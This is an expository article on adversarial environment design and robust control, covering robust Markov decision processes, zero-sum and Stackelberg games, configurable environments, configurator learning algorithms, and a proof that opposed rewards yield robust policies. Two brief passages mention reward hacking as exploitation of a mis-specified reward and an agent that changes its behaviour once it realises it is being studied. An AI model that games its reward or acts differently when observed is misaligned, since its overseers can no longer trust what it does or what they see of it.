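# Adversarial environment design and robust control for learning agents

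## Agents, environments and zero-sum games

Adversarial environment design is a family of methods for training a learning agent, meaning a program that chooses actions to earn as much reward as it can. A second party, the configurator, picks training environments that expose the agent's weaknesses. Robust control is the older engineering discipline of building controllers that work acceptably under every condition in a stated range. Both treat whatever the designer does not know about the environment as an opponent's move, and prepare for that opponent. Much of the practical demand comes from robotics, because engineers train robots in simulators and no simulator matches the real world exactly.

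A walking robot shows the difficulty. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a two-legged, point-footed robot weighing about 19 kg. During training they varied the robot's payload between −1 and 3 kg (a negative payload makes the robot lighter than its nominal weight) and the ground's friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.2. In separate tests, they then mounted 15 kg on the real robot's torso and had it walk on an oil-coated plastic sheet. The controller failed every trial in both tests.

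Because the robot trained on the narrow range fell over, the same researchers tried a wider range that covered both tests, with payloads up to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5. The resulting controller was too cautious to do its job. In simulation, it stayed up by sinking into a deep crouch and walking on its knees, which they counted as failure because the task was to walk upright. The problem is how to choose training environments when nobody knows exactly which one the agent will meet.

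Better measurement can only partly close the gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, trace part of the mismatch to physical parameters such as friction and mass, which are hard to measure and can change over time. Sometimes no setting of the parameters would be right. In the real-robot trials of *PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed manipulation, the most common failure was an object slipping unexpectedly. The researchers attributed this mainly to friction and contact. The cardboard deformed where the robot touched it, but their simulator treated it as rigid. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, small errors also compound, because an early mistake moves the robot into an unfamiliar state, where its next action is worse.

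### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a finite version with a set of states, a set of actions, and a starting state, which may be drawn at random. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and each transition has a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For the walking robot, the state would include joint angles and velocities, and an action would be a command to the motors. Friction and payload affect P, so the same command in the same posture leads to a different state on an oily floor than on a dry one.

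A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and it may choose at random. The simplest kind always takes the same action in the same state. Once a policy and a set of transition probabilities are fixed, so is the expected return, the average total reward with later rewards counting for less:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

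Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over all the randomness, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how heavily an agent's return can depend on P. The example has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one, while action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The agent returns to the start from either the good or the bad state, and it collects a reward of 1 each time it leaves the good state. With γ = 0.9, an agent that begins at the start has an expected return of about 4.74p if it always takes action 1 and 4.74(1 − p) if it always takes action 2. An agent that believes p is 0.9 will take action 1 and expect a return of 4.26. If p is actually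 0.1, its expected return is 0.47.

Memory can help the agent here. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. An agent that tosses a coin at every visit to the start earns 2.37 on average. An agent that tosses a coin only once, then repeats the action if it led to the good state and switches if it did not, earns 4.29 whichever value p has. How well an agent can cope with an unknown environment therefore depends on which policies it is allowed to use and on whether the environment stays the same long enough for the agent to learn about it.

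### Zero-sum games

The return R(π, P) depends on both π and P, but the agent controls only the policy π. Game theory studies outcomes that depend on more than one party's choices. Its simplest case is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the standard form, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, and if player 1 receives K, player 2 receives −K.

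In this small game with invented numbers, the row player picks one of two gaits for a robot and the column player picks the conditions. Each entry is the amount the row player receives and the column player loses.

| | Heavy load, dry floor | No load, oily floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff gait | 4 | 0 |
| Soft gait | 1 | 3 |

A best response is a choice that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the opponent. The row player's best response to the heavy load is the stiff gait. The column player's best response to the stiff gait is the oily floor. The row player's best response to the oily floor is the soft gait, and the column player's best response to the soft gait is the heavy load. These best responses form a cycle, so no pair of single choices is stable.

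Suppose one player moves after seeing the other's choice. If the row player commits first, the stiff gait guarantees only 0 and the soft gait 1, so the most the row player can guarantee is 1. This is the maximin value, the maximum over the row player's choices of the minimum that the column player can then impose. If the column player commits first, the row player can get 4 against the heavy load and 3 against the oily floor, so the column player can hold the row player to 3 but no lower. This is the minimax value. In any zero-sum game, the maximin value is at most the minimax value, because a player who sees the opponent's move can always ignore it. Here the two values differ by 2, so each player does better by 2 when moving second than when moving first.

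The gap between the maximin and minimax values closes when both players can choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's options, and a pure strategy is a single option played with certainty. If the row player uses the stiff gait with probability 1/3 and the soft gait with probability 2/3, the average payoff is 2 under both the heavy load and the oily floor, so the column player gains nothing by preferring either condition. If the column player chooses each condition with probability 1/2, both gaits earn 2 on average, so the row player gains nothing by preferring either gait. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that each is a best response to the other. With mixed strategies allowed, the maximin and minimax values of this game are both 2.

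This was no accident of the numbers. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the maximin and minimax values are equal once the players may use mixed strategies. Game theorists call this the minimax theorem, and the common number the value of the game. Wald spells out the consequence: when both players use their minimax strategies, neither can do better by finding out the other's strategy. (Finding out the result of the other's coin toss would still help, of course.)

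The maximin and minimax values can differ when players have infinitely many strategies. In Wald's example, two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger number wins one unit from the other. Whatever mixed strategy a player commits to, the opponent can name a number so large that it almost always wins. The maximin value is therefore −1 and the minimax value is 1, even with mixed strategies. A friction coefficient can take infinitely many values, so the theorem for finite games does not by itself guarantee that the two values are equal in the robot's case.

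### Three ways to plan for an unknown environment

A designer who does not know P can pick a single best guess and find the policy that maximises the return under it. This works well when the guess is good. Dai and colleagues tested this in simulation by fitting the payload and friction to recorded motion, then training for the fitted values. With the 15 kg load, the robot completed 96% of the test segments without failing. On slippery ground, where the fit gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25, it completed none.

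Even a small error can be expensive. Petrik (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, works through a pest-control problem in which the state is the size of an insect population and the actions are no spraying or one of four pesticides. The best policy for the estimated model returns $8,820. Petrik then shifts the transition probabilities against the farmer, by a total of at most 0.05 in absolute terms, and the same policy loses $6,725. (A later slide puts the loss at $7,961.)

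A second approach is to choose a probability distribution over environments and maximise the average return across it. Domain randomization does this by training the agent on configurations (full settings of the environment's changeable parameters) drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the agent's performance. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, among them the mass of each link of the arm and the friction of the puck, and drew fresh values for most of them at the start of each episode. Their policy had an internal memory, so it could infer the environment's dynamics from recent motion. It performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, without any real-world training.

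An average can hide a bad case, though. Suppose the designer of the gait game expects the heavy load three times in four. The stiff gait then averages 3 and the soft gait 1.5, so the designer picks the stiff gait, which earns nothing on oil. The robot that walked on its knees shows a different problem, which is that one policy can perform worse when it has to suit very different conditions. Randomization alone does not fully explain that failure. Dai and colleagues trained a controller on the same wide range that inferred the conditions from its recent history. It succeeded in 70% of the simulated segments with the load and 95% of those on slippery ground, though it tracked its commanded speed less accurately than a controller they had adapted to each condition.

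The remaining approach needs no probabilities. The designer draws up an uncertainty set, the collection of environments regarded as possible, and looks for the policy whose lowest return over that set is as high as it can be:

maximise over π the minimum over P in the set of R(π, P)

This is the maximin value again, with the agent as the row player and the environment as the column player. In Petrik's example, a policy planned this way returns $7,125 if the estimated model is right and loses $27 in the worst case. The farmer gives up $1,695 in the expected case as a kind of insurance premium. Whether it is worth paying depends on how seriously the farmer takes the worst case, which the formula doesn't determine.

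Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a worst-case solution is also optimal on average against one particular distribution, which he called the least favourable. In the gait game, that distribution is the column player's even split between the two conditions. Worst-case planning finds its distribution by solving the game, whereas in domain randomization the designer specifies one beforehand.

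### Where worst-case planning came from

The idea arose in at least three fields. In statistics, Wald outlined a general theory of decisions in 1939 and by 1945 had recognised its connection to von Neumann's games. In the statistical version, the statistician chooses a procedure and Nature chooses the true state of affairs. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) showed that worst-case solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Because Nature's choice is unknown, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were hostile, though he did not think it really was.

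Control engineers came to the idea through disturbances such as gusts of wind and sensor noise. In the 1980s they developed H-infinity control, in which the designer limits the damage that the worst disturbance of a given size can do.

The roots of robust Markov decision processes go back at least to the 1950s. Petrik's history begins with Scarf's 1958 work on managing inventory. Silver (1963) wrote an MIT technical report on decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities or rewards. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem both as a game and by averaging over a prior distribution, and gave algorithms for the worst-case version.

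The modern form dates from two papers published in 2005. Iyengar (2005), who had circulated the work in 2002 as *Robust dynamic programming*, assigned a set of possible transition distributions to each state-action pair. He proved that, when these sets have a certain structure, the main results for ordinary decision processes carry over to the worst case. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) addresses the practical problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which in many real problems are estimated far from accurately.

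## The configurator and its reward

The opponent in a robust Markov decision process is a planning device, and nobody is actually shifting the transition probabilities against Petrik's farmer. In other problems, a person does set part of the environment. For example, a race engineer adjusts a car's wings before the driver goes out, and a supermarket owner decides which products to shelve together. How far the agent should guard against this person depends on what the person is trying to achieve.

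### A configurator that shares the agent's reward

Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, modelled the friendly case. A configurable Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with a set 𝒫 of available ones, each of them a configuration. It also specifies the set Π of policies open to the agent. States, actions, rewards and the discount factor stay as they were. A solution is a policy and a configuration that together give the highest return:

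maximise over π in Π and P in 𝒫 the return R(π, P)

Both choices serve the same goal, so it makes no difference who moves first. In the gait game, a helpful configurator would pick the heavy load on a dry floor, the robot would use the stiff gait, and the return would be 4.

Metelli and colleagues keep the engineer's adjustments separate from the driver's actions, rather than treating them as extra actions, because a configuration is chosen once at the start of an episode, whereas the agent acts at every step. Merging the two would also make it hard to limit what the configurator may change, or to separate the effect of the policy from that of the configuration.

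Learning a policy and a configuration together is difficult. A policy learned in a poor configuration may do badly in a good one, and a poor policy gives misleading evidence about which configuration is best. Safe Policy-Model Iteration therefore changes them gradually. In each round, it picks a target policy and a target configuration that look better than the current pair, then moves part of the way towards them. It chooses the size of each move to maximise a lower bound on the improvement, so the return never falls. However, the algorithm can get stuck, because the route to the best pair may pass through worse ones.

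On a simulated racetrack, the best setting for the car's stability was a mixture of the extreme settings, but the algorithm used maximum high-speed stability while the driving was still rough and moved to the mixture later. The best configuration for learning can therefore differ from the best one for racing. Metelli (2022), in *Configurable Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar benefit in a more detailed car simulator, where an algorithm that tuned the wings and brake balance along with the driving policy learned faster and reached a higher return than one that kept the original set-up.

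### Different rewards and opposed rewards

*Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) gives the configurator its own reward. The model has two reward functions, r_A for the agent and r_C for the configurator, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state. An episode lasts H steps, and each party's return, R_A(π, P) or R_C(π, P), is the expected sum of its own rewards. Despite the name, the definition does not require the two reward functions to conflict.

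The race engineer is at one end of a scale, where the configurator and the agent have the same reward (r_C = r_A). The supermarket owner is somewhere in the middle. In a simplified market that Ramponi and colleagues simulated, the customer loses 1 at each step but gets 0.9 back on reaching a product on the shopping list. The owner earns 1 whenever the customer passes any product. Both benefit when the customer passes a wanted product, but their interests conflict over detours past other products.

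Cases with the same setting can belong at different places on this scale. In their 2018 paper, Metelli and colleagues describe a supermarket supervisor who arranges products to satisfy the customer, and a teacher who tries to help the student. But in the 2021 experiments, the teacher earns more reward for setting harder exercises, which the student would rather avoid.

At the far end of the scale the rewards are opposed. Since both must lie between 0 and 1, one can't simply be the negative of the other. The natural definition is r_C = 1 − r_A in every state. Over an episode of exactly H steps this gives

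R_C(π, P) = H − R_A(π, P)

The two returns always add up to the constant H, so subtracting H from the configurator's return makes the game zero-sum without changing the configurator's preferences.

This no longer holds if either party can affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps in configuration 1 and the agent earns 0.6 per step, while in configuration 2 it lasts four steps and the agent earns 0.5 per step. The agent's returns are 6 and 2. A configurator that earns one minus the agent's reward gets 4 and 2, so both parties prefer configuration 1. The configurator gets a bonus of 1 for every step the episode continues, which can outweigh its incentive to harm the agent. One remedy is to count the steps after an early finish as well, giving the agent 0 and the configurator 1 for each. With H = 10, the configurator's returns become 4 and 8, and the two parties'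 interests are fully opposed again. Another remedy is to drop the restriction to [0, 1] and set r_C = −r_A.

### Who moves first

With separate rewards, "the best policy and configuration" no longer has an obvious meaning. Metelli distinguishes two cases by whether the agent knows the configurator exists.

An unaware agent takes any change in its surroundings for natural drift, and adopts the best policy for whatever configuration it finds. The configurator can exploit this by working out the agent's best response to each configuration, written β(P), and choosing accordingly:

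P* maximises R_C(β(P), P), where β(P) maximises R_A(π, P) over π

This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when a leader commits first and a follower responds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes reward design in the same terms. The designer, as leader, commits to a reward function, and the learning agent, as follower, responds with an optimal policy. On this reading, reward hacking occurs when the follower exploits the leader's mistake in specifying the reward.

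An aware agent can reason about the configurator just as the configurator reasons about it. Metelli models this as a simultaneous game whose solution is a Nash equilibrium:

π* maximises R_A(π, P*) over π, and P* maximises R_C(π*, P) over P

The Stackelberg version needs one more rule, because the agent may have several equally good responses that are worth different amounts to the configurator. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the agent picks the response that the configurator likes best. In a weak one, as Ramponi and colleagues define it, the agent picks the one the configurator likes least. (Metelli describes the weak rule as breaking ties in the follower's favour, but that can't decide anything, since the follower is indifferent between tied responses.)

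When the rewards are fully opposed, the tie-breaking rule is irrelevant, because responses that tie for the agent also tie for the configurator. The order of moves can still matter. Ramponi and colleagues say that full opposition yields a robust policy, but in the gait game a configurator that commits first chooses the oily floor. The agent responds with the soft gait, which would earn only 1 under the heavy load.

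### An adjustable obstacle

A small test problem in the 2021 paper illustrates all of this. The agent's goal is to cross a 3 × 3 grid, from the middle of the left side to an exit in the middle of the right side, in as few steps as possible. When the agent tries to move right from the central cell, an obstacle there stops it with probability p, which the configurator sets beforehand. The configurator receives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends in the central cell and 0 otherwise.

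The original version also has a 10% chance that the agent's move fails and a limit of ten steps. Without these complications, the direct route takes one step into the centre and then, on average, 1/(1 − p) attempts to get out, while going round the edge takes four steps. The agent therefore pushes through the obstacle as long as p is below 2/3. Above that, it can either go round the edge or enter the centre and leave sideways, which also takes four steps.

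| Stopping probability p | Agent's average steps to the exit | Average steps in the centre if ties favour the configurator | Average steps in the centre if ties go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5/9 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The configurator earns the most when the obstacle is just weak enough to be worth pushing against. Under the strong rule, it chooses p = 2/3 and earns 3. That choice earns nothing under the weak rule, so the configurator has to choose a slightly lower p. If it can only choose multiples of 1/9, it chooses 5/9 and earns 2.25.

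The two parties' interests conflict, but their rewards are not fully opposed. Under the strong rule, raising p from 2/3 to 1 cuts the configurator's reward from three points to one, although the agent takes four steps either way. Under the weak rule, both parties do better with no obstacle (p = 0) than with a solid one (p = 1). A fully opposed configurator would get 1 point for every step before the agent reached the exit, so its reward would be the same for any p from 2/3 upwards.

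Now suppose that the agent is aware of the configurator and the two choose simultaneously. If the agent's policy included any pushing, the configurator would gain by setting p to 1, which would make the obstacle solid and pushing pointless. The agent therefore never pushes in a Nash equilibrium, and the configurator earns at most 1. If the configurator instead commits to p = 2/3 in advance, it earns 3, because the agent can count on getting through eventually. Committing first never helps a player in a zero-sum game, so it helps here only because the interests of the configurator and the agent partly coincide.

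### Learning how the agent responds

A real supermarket owner doesn't know what is on the customers' shopping lists, so can't calculate their best responses. Ramponi and colleagues studied a configurator that has to learn the agent's responses by trial. It knows its own reward and the transition probabilities of M configurations, but not the agent's reward. In each episode it selects a configuration and watches what the agent does. Its regret after K episodes is the total difference between the return of the best configuration and the returns of those it chose, measured in its own reward.

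A standard solution is UCB1, an algorithm designed for choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. It adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for machines it has tried less often, and plays the machine with the highest total. Since the payouts are noisy, a good machine can have a low average by chance, so UCB1 keeps going back to machines with low averages, at longer and longer intervals. Its regret grows without limit as the logarithm of the number of episodes, so each tenfold increase in episodes adds roughly the same amount.

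UCB1 uses only the configurator's total return, while Action-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (AfOCL) also uses the agent's individual actions. For every configuration, state and time step, AfOCL keeps a list of the actions the agent might take, which at first contains every action. Once the configurator observes the agent's action in one of these situations, AfOCL deletes all the other actions from that list. It then works backwards from the last step to calculate the highest possible return in each configuration, assuming that the agent always takes the listed action that is best for the configurator. For each configuration, it takes the lower of this estimate and UCB1's, and it plays the configuration with the highest resulting value.

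A solid obstacle looks very attractive to this configurator at first, because the agent might push against it for the whole episode. Once the configurator has seen the agent walk round the edge, it no longer has reason to hope for that. The agent's best response to a given configuration stays the same, so one observation settles what it does in that situation. The configurator can therefore waste only a limited number of episodes, and its expected regret stays below a ceiling proportional to

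M × H³ × S² × ρ

where S is the number of states. The factor ρ equals 1 if the agent never randomises and is at most S × H if it does. Recording a single action works even for an agent that randomises, because under the strong rule all the actions it mixes are equally good for the configurator.

The upper bound on regret is very loose. For the 3 × 3 grid with ten configurations and ten steps, it is at least 810,000 before any constant factor, while the configurator's regret over 2,000 episodes can't exceed 20,000. The theorem shows that the regret eventually stops growing, but only the experiments give evidence of how soon.

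AfOCL has to learn about every configuration separately. A second algorithm, Reward-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (RfOCL), avoids this when the configurator can also observe a noisy version of the agent's reward. The reward is the same in every configuration, so observing it in one helps to predict the agent's behaviour in all the others. RfOCL keeps a range of plausible values for the reward in each state and uses it to calculate a range for the long-run value of each action. If the top of one action's range is below the bottom of another's, the agent will not choose the first, and the algorithm can rule it out without having observed the agent in that situation.

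This gives an upper bound on regret that doesn't depend on the number of configurations. The bound requires the agent to have some minimum chance of visiting every state in every configuration. It grows as that minimum gets smaller, and when the agent's best action is only slightly better than the next one, since the two then take longer to tell apart.

In the grid experiments with 10 and 30 configurations, the regret of AfOCL and RfOCL levelled off while UCB1's kept rising. RfOCL stopped choosing inferior configurations within 500 episodes. Its advantage over AfOCL grew with the number of configurations, as the theory predicts. In further tests with up to 200 configurations and 5,000 episodes, RfOCL's regret levelled off every time, but AfOCL's did not in the largest test. When Ramponi and colleagues broke the condition that the agent can visit every state, the two algorithms performed about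 equally well and still beat UCB1.

All these agents played an exact best response from the first episode. An agent that was still learning would change its behaviour, so a record of its first action would soon be out of date. Even an expert agent can cause problems if it switches between equally good policies from one episode to the next. To keep AfOCL's guarantee in that case, the researchers had to assume that all those policies reach the same states. They also left out the cost of changing the environment, which would be considerable for a supermarket.

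### Other models of environment design

The idea of influencing an agent through its surroundings is older than the configurable decision process. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) describes an "interested party" that wants an agent to behave in a certain way but can't give it orders. A website owner, for instance, might rearrange the page so that visitors contribute more. The interested party has a set of changes it may make and a goal function that assigns a value to each combination of a change and the agent's resulting decision. The agent doesn't have to be solving a Markov decision process.

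If the interested party knows the agent's preferences, it looks for the change with the highest guaranteed value, assuming that the agent breaks ties in the way that is worst for the interested party (the weak Stackelberg rule). If it doesn't know them, it guesses preferences that fit everything the agent has done so far and tries a change that would work well if the guess were right. If the result is worse than expected under that guess, it rules the guess out. When the set of possible preferences is finite, this takes at most as many rounds as there are possibilities, plus a small number of rounds to narrow down the best achievable value.

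Ramponi and colleagues distinguish their work from this framework by saying that the older configurator already knows the agent's best-response function. This is only partly true, because the configurator knows the rule by which the agent turns preferences into decisions but may have to learn the preferences. Both approaches rely on an agent that responds to each environment without considering how its choices affect later ones. An agent that realised its choices were being studied might act against its immediate interest to get a better environment later.

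Opposed rewards appear in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Design Games*, whose authors wanted to automate the design of difficult game levels. Their general model allows the environment any objective, but they concentrate on one that is exactly the negative of the agent's return:

minimise over P the maximum over π of R_A(π, P)

The method optimises P by exchanging the roles of agent and environment. For the environment, a "state" is the agent's current state together with its action, and an "action" is the choice of the next state. The transition probabilities are then the environment's policy, so ordinary policy-improvement methods can adjust them. In practice, the method alternates between making the environment harder for the current agent and retraining the agent. This process may not converge, as the cycle of best responses in the gait game shows.

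Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on mazes in which the agent looks for the shortest way from one corner to the opposite one. In one version, the environment distributes a total blocking probability of 1 over the cells of a 5 × 5 grid, with at most 0.5 in any one cell. The method found the most damaging arrangement, which puts 0.5 in both cells next to the start or both cells next to the end, because the agent must pass through one of them. How much harm an adversary can do depends heavily on what it may change, and here even the best arrangement adds an average of only one step to an eight-step route.

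In another version, the environment built solid walls one at a time and could not block the exit. The mazes it built depended on the agent. Against an agent that always found the shortest path, it built a long, narrow corridor with no forks. Against an imperfectly trained neural network, it built many forks. Against an agent that searched every branch to its end before turning back, it made large open areas with a single entrance. An environment with opposed rewards can thus find the weaknesses of a particular agent. The experiments measured how difficult the mazes were but did not test whether training on them made an agent better at other mazes.

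More recent work returns to the helpful end of the scale. Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Change the World*, let the agent itself configure the environment over a series of episodes. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a fast river and can first put down stepping stones, some of which the current may carry away. They represent this with two linked decision processes. The lower one is the crossing itself. In the upper one, the state is the lower level's entire set of transition probabilities P, and an action b is an attempt to change it. The reward for such an attempt is

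the average over the resulting P′ of the best return under P′, minus the cost of b

The algorithm first finds the best return under each available P, then plans the sequence of changes as in any other decision process. More levels can be added, as in a three-level example where legislation shapes a central bank's policy, which in turn shapes the economy. Earlier configurable processes involved a single choice of configuration, whereas here the agent may accept a loss now to reach a better environment several episodes later.

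The plan depends on accurate estimates of P. If each estimated transition distribution is off by at most δ (the largest error in the probability of any event), the estimated return can be off by as much as γδV/(1 − γ), where V is the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 9% of V. In simulated tests, planned changes raised returns, but random ones sometimes lowered them. *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to a simulated robot arm that must bring its fingertip close to a target. Despite the paper's title, the upper level shares the arm's reward, and it may move the target in exchange for a penalty.

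## Why opposed rewards can yield a robust policy

A robust policy is one whose lowest return over the uncertainty set is as high as possible. In their discussion of related work, Ramponi and colleagues write that when the agent and the configurator have opposite reward functions, the resulting equilibrium "corresponds to a robust policy", because the configurator puts the agent in the worst possible environment. This is true of a Nash equilibrium, but not always when the configurator commits first, which is the case their algorithms are designed for.

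### The proof

Suppose that the policy π* and the configuration P* form a Nash equilibrium, that P* belongs to the uncertainty set 𝒫, and that the configurator's return is the negative of the agent's. (If the configurator may choose at random, P stands for its mixed strategy.) P* is a best response to π*, and the configurator gains exactly what the agent loses, so P* must be a configuration in which π* earns the least:

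(1) R(π*, P) ≥ R(π*, P*) for every P in 𝒫

The agent's policy is also a best response to P*, so no other policy earns more there:

(2) R(π, P*) ≤ R(π*, P*) for every policy π

Write v for the equilibrium return R(π*, P*). By (1), an agent that uses π* gets at least v in every configuration. Now take any other policy π. Its lowest return over the set can't exceed its return in P*, which by (2) is at most v:

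minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ≤ R(π, P*) ≤ v

No policy can therefore guarantee more than v, which makes π* robust.

In the gait game, the proof shows that no policy can beat the guarantee of 2 from the equilibrium mixture of gaits.

The proof doesn't use the Markov property or any other property of decision processes. It covers policies with memory and policies that randomise, and it works for any uncertainty set as long as an equilibrium exists. If the players of the gait game can't randomise, there is no equilibrium, so the proof doesn't apply. The soft gait is still the best single choice, and it guarantees 1.

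Both inequalities are needed. When the configurator in the gait game chooses each condition half the time, both gaits average 2, so the stiff gait is a best response to the equilibrium configuration and satisfies (2), but it fails (1) because it earns nothing on oil. Training an agent to do as well as possible in P* is therefore not enough to make it robust.

At a Nash equilibrium (π*, P*) of a zero-sum game, it makes no difference who moves first. If the configurator commits to P*, the agent's best return is v. If it commits to any other configuration, the agent can still get at least v by using π*. The minimax value is therefore v, the same as the maximin value. The pair (π*, P*) is called a saddle point because, like the height at the middle of a saddle, the return there is at its highest when only the policy varies and at its lowest when only the configuration varies.

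Grand-Clément also proves the converse. Let π̂ be a robust policy and P̂ a configuration in which the best attainable return is as low as possible. Then

maximin value = min over P of R(π̂, P) ≤ R(π̂, P̂) ≤ max over π of R(π, P̂) = minimax value

If the two ends are equal, everything in between is equal, so π̂ and P̂ are best responses to each other. A saddle point therefore exists exactly when the maximin and minimax values are equal and some policy and configuration attain them. Since the argument works for any choice of π̂ and P̂, every robust policy then forms an equilibrium with every configuration that attains the minimax value. If there are several equilibria, the agent can use its policy from any of them without knowing which one the configurator chose.

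An approximate equilibrium gives an approximate guarantee. Suppose changing only the configuration could lower the agent's return by at most 0.1, and changing only the policy could raise it by at most 0.2. Then, by the same two steps, the agent's guarantee is within 0.3 of the best possible. These limits must hold for every configuration in the set and every available policy, which is much harder to check than whether a training run has stopped improving.

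### When the rewards are not opposed

This example shows what the opposed rewards contribute. An agent has two policies, A and B, and a configurator has two configurations. The entries are the agent's returns.

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 0 |
| Policy B | 2 | 2 |

With opposed rewards, B and configuration 2 form an equilibrium. The agent would get 0 instead of 2 by switching to A, and the configurator can't change the agent's return because B yields 2 in every configuration. Mixing in A with probability x would lower the agent's guaranteed return to 2 − 2x, so B is the only robust policy.

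Now suppose the configurator prefers configuration 1, perhaps because it is cheaper to maintain. It gets a reward of 1 there and 0 in configuration 2, whatever the agent does. It therefore chooses configuration 1, and the agent responds with A for a return of 3. This is the only equilibrium, whether the two move simultaneously or the configurator commits first. But A earns 0 in configuration 2, so the equilibrium policy is not robust. The proof fails at inequality (1) because the configurator no longer has a reason to choose the configuration that is worst for A.

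However, the proof does not require fully opposed rewards, only inequality (1), which holds when the configurator's equilibrium choice is the worst one for the agent's equilibrium policy. In the simplified version of the adjustable obstacle, for example, the agent's equilibrium policy is robust even though the two parties' interests partly coincide. The agent never pushes in a Nash equilibrium, so it takes four steps whatever the stopping probability, and no policy can guarantee fewer because the obstacle may be solid. If the configurator instead commits to a stopping probability of 5/9, the agent's best response is to keep pushing, and that policy would never reach the exit if the obstacle were solid.

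Opposed rewards help to find a robust policy, but once the agent has one, its guarantee holds whatever the configurator's goal. Policy B earns 2 in both configurations, so it earns 2 whether the configurator is hostile, indifferent, or choosing by accident. Similarly, a supermarket customer who plans for the worst shelf arrangement will do at least as well as planned under any arrangement the owner can choose. A designer can therefore train an agent against an imaginary adversary without believing that a real one exists.

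Policy A returns 3 if the configurator chooses configuration 1 and 0 otherwise, while policy B returns 2 in either case. An agent that plays B therefore gets 1 less than it could have in configuration 1. Whether the guarantee is worth that loss depends on how likely configuration 1 is. If its probability is q, A returns 3q on average, so a designer who cares only about the average should choose A when q is above 2/3.

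The guarantee also has limits unrelated to motive. If the designer left a third configuration, in which B earned −5, out of the uncertainty set, the guarantee of 2 would not hold there. When the policy or the environment is random, the guarantee applies to the average return. The robot that mixes its gaits averages 2 on oil, but it uses the stiff gait on a third of its runs and earns nothing on those.

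### When the configurator moves first

The proof applies to the simultaneous game that Metelli uses for an agent aware of the configurator. When the agent is unaware and the configurator commits first, a configurator with opposed rewards limits the agent to the minimax value, which Grand-Clément calls the "worst-case best return". A robust policy instead guarantees the maximin value, or "best worst-case return". The configurator that commits first looks for the environment where even the best policy earns the least, which need not be the environment where any particular policy does worst. Ramponi and colleagues use this order of moves, so their remark about robustness does not follow for the equilibrium they define.

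In the game with policies A and B, the order makes no difference because a saddle point exists. The agent can get a return of at most 3 in configuration 1 and at most 2 in configuration 2, so the configurator commits to configuration 2 and the agent plays B. The gait game has no saddle point in single choices, but the agent's response to the oily floor, the soft gait, happens to be the better single choice. Grand-Clément's example with a start state, a good state and a bad state shows a clearer failure.

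In that example, action 1 leads from the start to the good state with probability p, and action 2 with probability 1 − p. Suppose the configurator must set p to 0 or 1 and keep it there for the whole run. An agent that knows p passes through the good state on every second step, collecting 1 each time, and with γ = 0.9 it earns

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

This is true for both values of p, so the minimax value is 4.74. If the configurator commits to p = 1, the agent can respond by always taking action 1, but the same policy would earn nothing under p = 0.

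The table compares this policy with three others. An agent that "learns" keeps repeating its first action if that led to the good state and otherwise switches permanently.

| Policy | Return if p = 1 | Return if p = 0 | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Take action 1 first, then learn | 4.74 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
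| Toss a coin first, then learn | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

Without memory, the agent can guarantee at most 2.37. If it takes action 1 with probability x at every visit, it earns 4.74x under p = 1 and 4.74(1 − x) under p = 0, and the smaller of these is highest at x = 1/2. With memory, it can guarantee 4.29.

No policy can guarantee more than that. Before the first transition the agent has no information about p, and each action leads to the good state under exactly one of p's two values. Its first choice is therefore worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 when averaged over both values. Its later choices can add at most 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 3.84. Its two returns therefore average at most 4.29, and the lower one can't be higher than the average.

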